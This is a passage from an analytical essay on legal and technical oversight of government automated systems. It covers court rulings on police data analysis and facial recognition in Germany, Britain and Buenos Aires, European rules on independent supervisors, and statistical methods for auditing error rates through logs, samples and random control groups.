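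Hesse amended its law in 2023, and GFF lodged a second complaint in June 2024, which argues that the legislature left essential rules to the police. The 2023 judgment allows some delegation, so the court will have to decide which rules the legislature must write itself. The court has already taken evidence on the technology. In March 2026 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, sent it the *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026), which has a section on whether anyone can audit the system. Hesse's Palantir licence is due to expire in 2027, as n-tv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026) reports, which gives the state a chance to reconsider the product as well as the law.

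Another complaint, GFF's *Verfassungsbeschwerde Art. 61a BayPAG* (2025), challenges Bavaria's law, partly for being too vague and for referring to provisions in other legislatures' statutes. Both complaints were still pending when Bäuerle wrote in September 2026.

GFF challenged North Rhine-Westphalia's law in October 2022. The state amended the law extensively in late 2025, and in February 2026 the court declined to hear the complaint. The police there are still allowed to use Gotham. The court's refusal to hear the complaint does not mean that it approved the amended law, so nobody yet knows whether the law would survive review.

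The federal government wants similar powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. Rohrbach (2026) argues in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the drafts leave important questions about discrimination, human control and effective legal protection unanswered. European law now applies alongside these statutes. Pfeffer (2026) writes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that police analysis tools usually count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and that the constitutional limits of this development are still open in many respects.

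GFF and several of these commentators oppose the new powers, and a police lawyer would probably describe the same statutes more favorably. But it is undisputed that three and a half years after the judgment, Hesse had a new law and was again before the same court.

### Police rules in Britain

British police use live facial recognition to check passers-by against a watchlist, but no act of parliament sets out specifically when they may do this. Each force writes its own policy, its senior officers approve deployments, and a court examines the policy if somebody sues.

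South Wales Police was the first force to lose such a case. In the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), Edward Bridges challenged its use of a facial recognition system called AFR Locate. The judges found that the force's rules left officers too much discretion. The force had said it might use the system at "all event types", a range the court called very broad and without apparent limits, according to GDPR Report's *Facial recognition technology used unlawfully by South Wales Police, court rules* (2020). The rules did not, for example, require reasonable grounds for thinking that people on the watchlist would be at the location, and they lacked clear criteria for who could be put on the list.

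London's Metropolitan Police faced a similar claim in 2024. That February, its cameras near London Bridge had mistaken Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, for his brother, who was on the watchlist. The brother was on bail, suspected of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson. Officers doubted they had the right man, but they questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. Thompson sued with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

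The force then rewrote its policy, as the High Court's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026) describes. It had decided to review the policy in March 2024, before it received the claim. In June it accepted that parts of the old policy were unclear and could make the force seem more permissive than it meant to be. It published the new policy on 11 September and later paid Thompson a settlement. The case continued as a challenge to the new policy.

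In April 2026 the High Court upheld the new policy, which permits deployments at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. The policy sets criteria for the watchlist and for locations, and requires senior authorisation. Before each deployment, officers must assess whether it is proportionate, including whether it could deter people from protesting. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges thought these rules "a far cry" from an individual officer's hunch.

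The judgment is narrow because the claimants argued only that the policy left officers too much discretion. They accepted that the police had the power to use the technology, did not argue that its use was disproportionate, and brought no claim under the public sector equality duty, which obliges public bodies to consider discrimination. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, concludes that this left significant questions unanswered.

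It also determined which evidence the judges admitted. The claimants had asked Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, to map the areas covered by the policy's criteria, to show that police could choose virtually any busy part of the city. The judges refused to admit his reports, saying that the policy's reach was a separate matter from its lawfulness. They added that busy streets and crime hotspots do not necessarily coincide.

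There is some logic to this. A rule that police may put cameras at any railway station would cover many places but leave officers little discretion. Whether it is right to scan everybody at every station is then a question of proportionality, which nobody had asked the court to decide in this case. The German judges did examine proportionality, so it mattered to them that one database was full of accident witnesses.

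Speed is one advantage of a police-written policy over a statute. The Metropolitan Police replaced its policy within six months of deciding to review it, while Hesse's second law is still in litigation. But a later commissioner could loosen the criteria just as quickly, without a vote in parliament. German constitutional law would not allow this arrangement for intrusive data analysis, because police there may specify the details only if a statute requires them to.

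London police are going ahead with more live facial recognition, although campaigners want them to wait for legislation. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported in June that the force planned to mount cameras on lampposts and similar structures in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people had passed such cameras and police had made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people scanned. A parliament debating the matter would presumably want to know what the arrests were for and how many people police wrongly stopped because of the software, since whether this is a good result depends on both.

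### Assessments that agencies write themselves

Before any of these approvals, the agency may have to write an impact assessment, which is meant to make it consider harm while it can still change the design. One objection is that the agency is assessing its own system. Its staff want the system, know it better than any reader of the assessment, and can play down the risks.

The Bridges case partly supports the objection. South Wales Police had completed a data protection impact assessment. The lower court found the force's documentation just about adequate, according to the legal blog Panopticon's *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that the assessment did not properly assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms and contained no measures to address them, though section 64 of the Data Protection Act requires both.

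The form was complete, yet two courts disagreed about whether it was adequate. An official with less time and legal training would probably not have judged it any better. The law firm Gowling WLG's *Facial recognition R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) concludes from the judgment that anyone assessing facial recognition should assume from the outset that the technology engages the right to privacy and is likely to infringe it. Someone who assumes that nobody's rights are at stake can finish the document quickly, because they have no reason to look for safeguards.

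The case also shows that a written assessment with gaps is more useful to an overseer than an undocumented belief that all is well. Because the force had written down its reasoning, judges could compare it with the statute and identify what was missing. With eKasa and HMRC's payroll check, there was no assessment for an outsider to test. However, the judges' finding depended on a claimant willing to appeal, and it came too late for the people whose faces the cameras in Wales had already scanned.

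The Metropolitan Police uses a more ambitious form of approval, with an assessment before each deployment that a senior officer has to act on. The High Court called these assessments and the possibility of refusing or changing a deployment a real and effective safeguard. The court's summary mentions no deployment that the force refused. Counting refusals would be a fairly simple way to test whether the procedure ever changes anything, although a low number could also mean that officers propose only deployments they expect to be approved.

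These are individual cases, and most became known because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how many assessments agencies complete or how good the typical one is. They do suggest that who reads an assessment matters more than the form used. If only the manager who wants to launch the system reads the assessment beforehand, its quality makes little difference.

Even a careful reviewer can approve a system only as it is on the day of approval. Slovak makers of cash register software must report their updates, but none of the approvals described here requires anything comparable for the state's own systems. The German court came closest when it said that where police use more complex software, the law may have to provide for the state to monitor how that software performs over time.

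## Independence, access and the power to stop a system

Software and its uses change after approval, so a body outside the agency has to be able to examine a system while it runs. The most detailed account of what the law must give this body comes from cases about secret surveillance, which the European Court of Human Rights summarised in *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026). The court examined every body that could have supervised Bulgaria's security agency and found that none offered effective protection.

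### What the Strasbourg court requires

In mid-2021 Bulgaria's caretaker interior minister announced that several authorities had been intercepting the communications of politicians and activists "nearly round the clock" during protests against the previous government. He had run the country's surveillance oversight bureau from 2013 to 2018. Krasimir Kanev, who chaired the Bulgarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights association, then asked the State Agency for National Security whether it had gathered intelligence on him or the association, and whether it had recruited informers among the association's members. The agency refused to answer, and two Bulgarian courts upheld the refusal.

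The Strasbourg judges did not object to the secrecy as such, since a security service could hardly work if it told everyone who asked whether it was watching them. But a person who learns nothing cannot complain about anything in particular. Somebody else therefore has to do the checking, and in paragraph 242 the court listed what this body needs. It must:

- be sufficiently independent
- ensure fair proceedings, in which both sides can put their case as far as possible
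- be able to obtain and examine all relevant material
- be able to consider properly whether the use of the data complies with the European Convention on Human Rights
- be able to give reasoned and legally binding decisions about the data

The mechanism must also work in practice. The list does not include funding, although Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had addressed overseers' budgets in its 2020 ruling on foreign intelligence.

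Much of the list comes from two judgments of 25 May 2021 on the bulk interception of communications, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*. The court credited supervisors who could see all relevant material, review its use from interception to destruction, and have data destroyed. They also used these powers regularly. People could complain to a review body without first showing that the state had probably intercepted their messages, something they could rarely have shown.

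Both countries still lost, because good supervision did not make up for every other defect. Britain's main failing was that nobody independent of the government authorised the interception. Sweden lost partly because people who complained got no reasoned decision.

### What was missing in Bulgaria

The court looked at the Bulgarian arrangements as a whole, because one body's strength can offset another's weakness. It began with the judges in Kanev's case, who had never seen the agency's files, if there were any, and had refused to order the agency to produce them even for their own inspection. They also accepted that disclosure would be harmful without knowing why the agency thought so. Judges are usually a country's most independent overseers, but here their independence was of little use because they had nothing to examine.

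It was unclear whether the Commission for the Protection of Personal Data, Bulgaria's main data protection authority, could inspect intelligence files or only such things as staff records. The law on the security agency allowed it to supervise the agency's handling of personal data, but the data protection law, as amended in 2019, did not apply to national security unless another law expressly provided for it. The commission had apparently never tried to find out how far its powers went. The court found no sign that it had checked the agency's operational data, except perhaps in a 2009 audit connected with the Schengen border system. In the one known case where someone asked it to look into the matter, it took the view that surveillance results were not personal data and that supervising such operations was not its job.

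The court accepted that data protection authorities can be an effective safeguard against intelligence services, but only if they can see the data directly. In 2022, it had found a Hungarian investigation inadequate because the authority there lacked direct access.

The National Bureau, the oversight body the minister had once headed, had a clearer task. It supervised "special means of surveillance", which include covert interception, but not the agency's other intelligence gathering, such as the use of informers. After Kanev wrote to it as well, the bureau sent letters asking the five authorities entitled to use such means whether they had used them against him. Three said no, and the other two, including the security agency, gave classified replies. The bureau read the replies and told Kanev that nothing indicated unlawful surveillance. As far as the court could tell, the bureau took no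 other steps to investigate.

An agency that has broken the law is unlikely to admit it when an overseer writes to ask. An overseer who cannot inspect the agency's files can only repeat the agency's account, which the person who complained may mistake for an independent finding.

The European Court of Human Rights had already identified the bureau's other faults in *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), a case that two lawyers and two associations brought over the surveillance laws in general. *Kanev* repeats four of its findings. Bulgarian law did not guarantee that all members of the bureau were independent of the authorities they supervised, and there were doubts about some members' qualifications. The bureau could not get unrestricted access to the agency's material or order any remedy, such as the destruction of recordings. *Ekimdzhiev* became final in April 2022, and four years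 later Bulgaria had apparently corrected none of these faults.

A special parliamentary committee could take up individual cases, but it could only report irregularities to prosecutors or other authorities. Its members needed no legal qualifications or experience, and it did not seem to have exercised detailed, regular control. The court found no evidence that the agency had ever reported to the government or the president specifically on how it handled operational data. General political supervision of this kind is neither independent nor likely to prevent abuse in an individual case.

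The court found a breach of the right to private life and correspondence. It did not find that the agency had spied on Kanev, and nobody outside the agency could establish whether it had. The court awarded 205.56 euros in costs but no compensation beyond the finding itself. It left Bulgaria to choose how to repair its system, under the supervision of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers. *Ekimdzhiev* gives reason to doubt that Bulgaria will do so quickly.

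*Kanev* is probably final. Such a judgment becomes final after three months unless one side requests review by the court's Grand Chamber, which is rarely granted, according to a Courthouse News article on another Bulgarian case. The three months ended in late July 2026. The published text carries only the standard notice that the judgment will become final, so it doesn't show whether either side requested a review.

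### From surveillance to taxes and benefits

Two of the seven judges in *Kanev*, Darian Pavli and Úna Ní Raifeartaigh, would have dismissed the case, mainly because Kanev had asked about intelligence methods instead of plainly asking for his data. In their dissent, they also thought the majority had mixed up data protection law and intelligence oversight, which have different origins and purposes. Intelligence oversight, they wrote, has developed piecemeal and takes a different form in each country. If it is a special case, its rules may not suit a tax or benefits office.

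The majority's wording is broader, however. Paragraph 242 applies whenever a public authority has legitimate grounds to restrict transparency because openness would frustrate the purpose of processing data or harm another valid interest. It mentions security services only as a frequent example. Tax authorities use the same argument to keep their risk criteria secret, since a trader who knows what triggers an inspection can stay just below the threshold. The paragraph seems to cover them too, but the judges wrote it in a surveillance case and could later confine it to such cases.

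A more practical objection is that a person who loses a benefit normally receives a decision and can appeal, whereas Kanev could not learn whether there was anything to appeal against. The Strasbourg requirements compensate for this lack of information, so people who have been told of a decision should need them less.

This is true of some of the requirements. An overseer of benefits, for example, has less need to hold adversarial hearings because tribunals already hold them. But an agency usually tells people the result of its decision and not how it chose their case. Suppose a tax office scores 100,000 businesses, inspects the 2,000 with the highest scores, and finds unpaid tax at 800 of them. Those 800 can appeal, but the appeal will be about the tax they owe, not the score. The other 1,200 went through an inspection that found no unpaid tax, and they have no adverse decision to challenge.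 The remaining 98,000 hear nothing, although by the Slovak court's reasoning the scoring interfered with their rights too. If the scores lead the office to inspect immigrants' shops far more often than their tax records justify, none of these businesses can tell from its own file.

Only somebody who can compare many files would notice. The overseer's access therefore matters as much in tax as in surveillance, and it should be easier to grant. The most common reason for refusing access is to protect informers, and a benefits office has none.

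The argument for binding powers is somewhat weaker for overseers that can publish their findings. An intelligence overseer often cannot, so an order may be its only way to change anything. A body that checks a tax office can publish a report, which parliament and the press can take up. Britain's National Audit Office cannot order HMRC to do anything, but its report on child benefit gave parliament a detailed account of what had gone wrong. Auditors who give orders may also later have to audit the results of their own decisions.

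But publicity works only if someone powerful takes an interest. An agency that expects large savings from a system may accept a critical report rather than give the system up, and people suspected of benefit fraud rarely have much political influence. At least one outside body needs the power to give orders, and those without it should be able to bring their findings to that body.

### Orders and independence in EU law

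In the European Union, the obvious candidate is the national data protection authority. Article 58 of the GDPR allows it to demand information, carry out audits, enter premises, and access all the personal data and equipment it needs. It can then warn or reprimand an agency, order it to comply with the law in a particular way by a particular date, or have data corrected or erased. It can also restrict or ban data processing, temporarily or permanently.

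The power to ban data processing is in effect a power to stop a system, because software cannot score people without processing their data. The Slovak court wanted someone to have this power but did not specify who. The GDPR had already given it to the Data Protection Office for tax and benefit systems.

The data protection authority's power to stop a system has several limits. The authority enforces data protection law, so it has a strong case if an agency uses inaccurate data or has no legal basis for using them. Its case is weaker if the software applies a wrong reading of social security law to accurate data, which is usually a question for the courts. Governments may exempt public bodies from fines, and an agency can challenge any order in court. The GDPR does not cover national security, which is why Bulgaria has an authority with an uncertain role. A separate directive covers police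 and prosecutors. It requires effective corrective powers but mentions a ban only as an example, so national parliaments have more freedom to weaken those powers.

EU law also requires data protection authorities to act with complete independence. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in three judgments against member states, under the directive that preceded the GDPR.

*Commission v Germany* (2010) concerned German states that had placed the authorities supervising private companies under government scrutiny. Germany argued that democratic accountability requires officials who give binding orders to answer to a government that answers to parliament. The court replied that parliament can appoint the head of an authority and require reports without letting the government intervene in the authority's decisions. It held that the risk of political influence was enough for a breach,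 because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to please the government. The court also observed that a government may itself want access to private databases, for example for taxation. This conflict of interest is more direct when the authority supervises the tax office.

Austrian law said that members of its data protection authority took no instructions, but the court still found a breach in *Commission v Austria* (2012). The member who managed the daily work was a federal official with a superior, the staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery, and the chancellor had a right to be informed about everything the authority did. Hungary reorganised its supervision and removed the data protection commissioner before his term ended. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the court ruled that a country may change its institutions but has to let the commissioner finish the term, because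 the threat of early dismissal could make an overseer obedient.

The criteria in these judgments are fairly easy for a government critic to check: who appoints the overseer, who employs the staff, and who can dismiss them. They cannot show whether an independent authority will use its powers. Bulgaria's data protection commission, for instance, may have had more power over the security agency than it ever tried to use.

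Under Article 77 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, public authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems. If this is not enough to establish whether a system has violated someone's rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, to organise a technical test.

This gives them documents and possibly a test, but no new power to order a correction. The documents may be what was missing for an equality body that can already take an agency to court, but they will change less for one that can only issue opinions. Many systems also fall outside the provision. The Act treats software that assesses people's eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, but according to its recitals, systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count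 as high-risk law enforcement systems. A simple data match, such as HMRC's comparison of benefit records with flights, may not count as AI.

### A court stops facial recognition in Buenos Aires

The city of Buenos Aires introduced its Fugitive Facial Recognition System in 2019. The system compared faces on street cameras with photographs of wanted people. It took the names from CONARC, the national list of fugitives, and the photographs from the national identity registry. City law allowed the police to search only for people on this list or named in a court order.

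The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA), which works on law and technology, sued in 2020. The Centro de Estudios Legales y Sociales (CELS), a human rights organisation, joined the case. The first judge, Roberto Gallardo, had the city's monitoring centre inspected and asked for the list of fugitives, which contained fewer than 40,000 people. He then asked the identity registry to name the people whose biometric data it had given the city. The police had made almost 10 million queries about 7.5 million people, according to CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality...* (2023).

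A query did not necessarily mean a search by camera, and ODIA's president later said that the requests did not state their purpose. A more conclusive report by a computer expert found 15,459 people in the system's search engine who were not on the fugitive list, according to Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026).

To discover the scale of the queries, the judge needed the authority to get records from two institutions outside the police and compare them, but he did not need to understand the algorithm. A letter like the Bulgarian bureau's, asking the police whether they had followed the law, would probably have produced nothing.

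The fugitive list itself was unreliable. When officials cleaned it up in 2020, it shrank from 46,000 records to 33,000. The official in charge of it acknowledged that using it for facial recognition could produce false positives. According to Amnesty International, police detained some people by mistake because the list was of poor quality.

Gallardo suspended the system in 2022, but the order did not last. That July the city's highest court removed him from the case at the city government's request and upheld its appeal against the suspension, as La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reports. Another judge, Elena Liberatori, took over. Her ruling of September 2022, *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022), declared the way the city had introduced the system unconstitutional. The appeals court agreed in April 2023 and set three conditions for switching it back on:

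- The oversight bodies have to exist and function properly.
- Someone has to investigate whether the system affects people differently depending on their personal features.
- The city has to inform the public about the system and report on how it operates.

The first condition makes this case unusual. The Slovak court accepted the oversight of the tax authority's internal data use because the law provided for it. The law in Buenos Aires also provided for oversight, but the judges found that it was not taking place and kept the system off for that reason. Their order was limited in the way the Slovak court had in mind, since it allowed the city to restart the system once it was repaired.

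The city had used the system in 2019 and 2020, so the searches and wrongful detentions were over by the time a judge stopped it. The case also required two organisations willing to litigate for years. An overseer with routine access could have compared the same lists in the first month.

The system was still suspended when Amnesty International wrote its August 2026 report. *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (Abel, 2026), an article on the small Argentine news site AgendAR, reports that by early October a court had lifted the suspension on condition that the system can be audited. The article names neither the court nor the date of the order. It also says that the supplier may no longer train its own AI on the city's camera footage. The city reportedly wants a new supplier, possibly the American company Clearview, and a procedure in which judges request each profile instead of the software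 importing the whole list automatically. If this happens, the litigation will have changed how the system works as well as delaying it.

A stop order binds only the parties to the case. *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025) describes similar systems spreading through several Argentine provinces during the suspension. Amnesty International found that the city itself kept buying cameras, drones and other surveillance equipment. The city also refused to disclose where the devices are.

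The dispute is now about the audit. In 2024 one side proposed a "black box" audit, which feeds images into the software and checks the answers without looking inside. ODIA's president called this inadequate for a critical state system. Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* reports that the security ministry suggested switching the system on and auditing it in operation, but the suggestion was not adopted. A more thorough audit would examine how the system handles data, and the most thorough would take the software apart and test each module. The contractor had said it could not provide any information because it only held a commercial licence for another company's product. A court can order a city to open its software to inspection, but the city may not have bought the right to do so.

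Abel reports that by October 2026 the parties were still discussing which kind of audit to carry out. A black box test could show whether the software misidentifies women more often than men, which would help to meet the second condition. It would not show who had loaded 15,459 people into the search engine without a warrant, because the software may have recognised their faces correctly.

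## Measuring errors: logs, samples and audits

An overseer with a legal right to inspect a system still has to find out whether its results are wrong and for how many people. This requires records of what the system did and an independent review of a well-chosen sample of cases.

### What a log must record

In two cases about security agencies, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court described the records that overseers need. The earlier case (Federal Constitutional Court, 2013) concerned the counter-terrorism database, in which police forces and intelligence services pool data on people they connect with international terrorism. The law already required the Federal Criminal Police Office, which runs the database, to log the time and purpose of each access, the authority responsible and the records it requested.

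The court required full records of every access and every change to the data. It also required that data protection commissioners receive these records in a form they can evaluate in practice, with enough information to match an entry to the process they are examining. Otherwise an agency could comply by logging millions of lines that no auditor can connect to a case.

Because people in such a database can rarely go to court, the judges required regular oversight, at intervals that "must not exceed a certain maximum of approximately two years". The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) applied the same limit to covert surveillance by the Federal Criminal Police Office. The law gave the federal data protection commissioner adequate powers, but the court found it unconstitutional on this point because it did not require audits "at regular intervals not exceeding approximately two years".

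In its 2016 ruling, the court also criticised gaps in the records. Only scattered provisions of the law required documentation. A judge's warrant did not fill the gaps, because it shows that police had permission for a measure, but not whether or how far they used it. Police could also destroy the records of their deletions too soon, and the court wanted those records to be still available at the commissioner's next audit. The same reasoning applies to any log. If an agency keeps entries for six months and the auditor comes every two years, nobody can check three quarters of the period.

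Two years is a long time between audits for a system that decides thousands of cases a week. Michigan's MiDAS program made fraud findings by computer alone for roughly two years, so that whole period could have fallen between two audits. HMRC's child benefit checks went wrong within months of the decision to postpone the payroll check. For such systems, it would make more sense to schedule audits by the number of decisions made, and to add one whenever the agency changes the software or the procedure around it.

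The German cases were mainly about who had looked at which data and what they did with them. An auditor who wants to reconstruct an automated assessment a year later needs more than that:

- the input data as they stood at the time, and where they came from
- the version of the program or model, with its settings and thresholds
- the score or result, and the rules that produced it
- what the official saw, changed and decided
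- the outcome of any later check or appeal

The original input matters because agencies correct their data. If an employer has since fixed a wrong wage report, rerunning the program gives the right answer and hides the mistake. The program's version also matters, since a small change in the settings can alter thousands of results.

German tax law already requires something similar of private companies. Section 87c of the Fiscal Code (English text in LawEuro's *I. General. 3rd Subchapter. Taxation principles, evidence*) requires makers of tax software to test a program before release and after every modification. They must keep the latest test record and a listing of the program for five years, or store the current version so that they can print it at any time. Section 88(5), which covers the risk software that tax offices use, contains no such duty.

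Detailed logs reduce privacy because they create another store of sensitive data. The German counter-terrorism law dealt with this by restricting the use of log data to purposes such as monitoring data protection and keeping the system running properly.

Even a complete log records only what the software did. For the families who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin, HMRC's log would have shown the matching program working as intended. Somebody had to compare the result with the facts to discover that the families still lived in Northern Ireland.

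### Why most flagged people can be innocent

Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000,000 claimants, of whom 1 per cent commit fraud. Its software detects 80 per cent of the fraudsters but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest claimants (its false positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
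| Total | 57,500 | 942,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 57,500 people the software flags, only 8,000, about 14 per cent, are guilty. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, so the small percentage of honest claimants it flags is many more people than the large percentage of fraudsters it flags. Statisticians call the proportion of claimants who are fraudsters, here 1 per cent, the base rate.

An agency could make this system sound good by truthfully reporting that it catches four fraudsters in five and is right about 94.9 per cent of all claimants. But a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99 per cent of them. An auditor has to ask for the share of flagged people who turn out to be guilty, which overall accuracy does not show. In this example 86 per cent of the accusations are false, though a reader could easily take the false positive rate of 5 per cent to mean that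 only 5 per cent are.

The base rate also limits the benefit of improving the software. For half of the flagged people to be guilty, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.8 per cent, with detection staying at 80 per cent. If instead 10 per cent of claimants were committing fraud, the unchanged software would flag 125,000 people, and 64 per cent of them would be guilty. A supplier's test results can therefore be accurate and still mislead an agency whose claimants differ from the people in the test. Testing a program on files that staff already find suspicious can mislead in the same way, because fraud is more common in those files.

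Whether 14 per cent is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. If an official reads each file before anyone contacts the claimant, the 49,500 false flags mainly take up working time, provided the official notices that they are false. If the agency stops payments before checking the files, 49,500 households lose their income.

### How many cases to check

In a real system nobody knows these figures, and an agency cannot investigate a million people to obtain them, but it can estimate them from a random sample. Experienced officials decide the sampled cases again from the beginning, preferably without knowing what the software concluded, and the auditor counts how often the officials and the software disagree.

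The size of the sample follows from a standard formula:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of cases, p is the error rate the auditor expects, and d is the acceptable margin of uncertainty. The value of z depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95 per cent. At this level, if auditors repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 out of 100 of their estimated ranges would contain the true rate. For an expected error rate of 5 per cent and a margin of one percentage point:

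n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

An auditor who checks 1,825 cases and finds 91 errors can conclude that the error rate is probably between 4 and 6 per cent, or 40,000 to 60,000 errors in a million decisions.

The formula omits the number of decisions because it hardly matters when the sample is a small part of the whole. About 1,825 cases are enough for one million decisions or for ten million, and an agency with only 10,000 decisions would still need to check about 1,540. Halving the margin to half a percentage point takes four times as many cases, about 7,300. An auditor with no idea of the error rate has to assume the least favourable value of p, 50 per cent, and needs 9,604 cases for a margin of one point.

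If an auditor checks 300 random cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1 per cent. At exactly that rate, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives roughly the highest error rate that remains plausible. Among a million decisions, a 1 per cent rate would mean 10,000 errors. To make a rate above 0.1 per cent implausible, the auditor would need about 3,000 cases without an error.

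Error rates are also harder to measure in small groups. If 5 per cent of claimants belong to a minority, a sample of 1,825 will contain about 91 of them. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the margin of error for this group is around 4.5 percentage points, so an auditor could not reliably distinguish equal treatment from an error rate almost twice as high. An auditor looking for discrimination has to draw a separate, larger sample from each group of interest.

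The agency must also know who belongs to the group, but it often has no data on ethnicity or origin. In the Netherlands, the economic planning bureau (CPB), the national statistics office (CBS) and the employee insurance agency (UWV) developed a tool for this in 2025. They tested one of UWV's selection algorithms for unequal treatment by linking UWV's data with other records on individuals. Such links let an auditor compare groups, although a difference between groups does not by itself prove that the algorithm treats anyone unfairly.

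The timing of the sample matters as much as its size. An agency could check 150 cases every month instead of 1,800 once a year. At an error rate of 5 per cent, it would find seven or eight errors in a typical month. If a change in the software pushed the rate to 40 per cent, the next sample would contain about 60. A monthly sample is too small to measure the rate precisely, but it would reveal a sudden failure within weeks.

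All of this assumes that the second decision is right. For a benefit with clear conditions, officials can usually establish whether a person qualified. They cannot do this for a prediction that someone will commit an offence, because it concerns the future and the agency's own intervention may change what happens. An auditor can only compare predictions with later events across many people, which takes longer and depends on how well the agency records those events.

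### Checking people the software did not flag

Agencies examine the cases their software selects. In the example above, an agency that thoroughly investigated all 57,500 flagged people would find 8,000 fraudsters and clear the other 49,500. It would then know how often a flag is right, but not how much fraud the software had missed, because the 2,000 undetected fraudsters are among the 942,500 people it did not investigate.

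A random control group solves this problem. The agency selects some cases at random, regardless of whether the software flagged them, and examines them as carefully as the flagged ones. Suppose it checks 1,825 unflagged claimants and finds four fraudsters. Each person in this sample represents about 516 others, so the best estimate is that the software missed around 2,070 fraudsters. Because this estimate rests on only four cases, the true number could plausibly be between 560 and 5,300. The agency can still conclude that its software detects between 60 and 93 per cent of fraud, which it could not have calculated from the flagged cases alone.

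Sampling flagged and unflagged people separately is better than drawing one sample from all claimants. A single sample of 1,825 people from the full million would include only about 105 with a flag, too few to measure precisely how often flags are right.

Without a control group, errors can also reinforce themselves. Imagine two districts, each with a fraud rate of 2 per cent. The software is slightly biased against the first district and sends 800 of the agency's 1,000 inspections there and 200 to the second. Inspectors find 16 cases in the first and 4 in the second. If the agency trains the next version of its model on the number of cases found, the first district will appear four times as fraudulent as the second. Random inspections would show the same rate in each.

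Random checks burden people who have given no cause for suspicion. If the investigation is intrusive, this may be a good reason to keep the control group small or to start by checking only the file. But the sample of 1,825 affects about 0.2 per cent of unflagged claimants, whereas the software flags 49,500 honest people. People picked by lot also have no grounds to suspect that their nationality or address played a part.

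### Random checks in German tax law

German tax law requires such a control group. The rule accompanied a reform that took effect on 1 January 2017, according to the chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*. Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, explained that officials were to handle only the risky tax returns and leave the rest to machines, a plan it welcomed in principle.

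Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code allows tax offices to use automated risk management systems to decide which returns need further investigation. As LawEuro gives the text, such a system must at least ensure that:

- a sufficient number of randomly selected cases go to officials for comprehensive review
- officials review the cases that the system picks out
- officials can also choose cases for comprehensive review themselves
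- regular reviews establish whether the system is fulfilling its objectives

The first of these rules covers returns that the software would have let through, including the fully automated assessments that no official otherwise sees. Officials must take account of facts that favour the taxpayer, so a comprehensive review should find people who paid too much as well as those who paid too little.

The section does not define what counts as a sufficient number or a regular interval, and it does not require anyone outside the tax administration to take part. It also forbids publishing details of the system if this could endanger the uniform and lawful collection of taxes. That rule is reasonable for the thresholds that trigger a check, but less convincing for the error rate in the random sample, since publishing it would do very little to help a tax evader avoid a flag.

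*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by Rhineland-Palatinate's state audit office (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz), found that tax offices selected cases at random, as the law required, but reviewed them no more thoroughly than other cases. Without a comprehensive review, the random selection did not serve its purpose.

A superficially checked control group can be worse than none, because it produces falsely reassuring figures. If 8 per cent of tax returns contain an error and a quick check finds only a quarter of those errors, the tax office will estimate an error rate of 2 per cent, even if the sample is properly random.

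Bavaria's auditors were similarly critical. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), a progress note by the state's supreme audit office (ORH), summarises the office's 2022 finding that the risk management system for income tax still had defects more than ten years after its introduction. The auditors recommended better data and a higher priority for the IT projects meant to test the system. They also questioned whether the state should keep one component, a model that sorts taxpayers into risk classes, because its defects were so serious.

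In May 2022 the Bavarian parliament asked the government to correct the defects and report back by the end of November. According to the ORH, the finance ministry's answer dealt with setting up quality assurance teams for the randomly selected cases. Parliament also asked the government to keep pressing for those IT projects within KONSENS, the programme through which Germany's federal and state governments develop tax software together. A state that wants to test its risk system may therefore have to wait for the joint programme to provide the means.

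An audit office can measure errors more directly by drawing its own sample. Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg's *Denkschrift 2012 Beitrag Nr. 20* (2012) describes a 2010 audit of how well the state's tax offices were assessing individuals. The auditors checked the legal substance of 5,000 representative cases from the 2006 tax year and compared the results with a 1996 study. A sample of this size would measure an error rate of 5 per cent to within about 0.6 percentage points.

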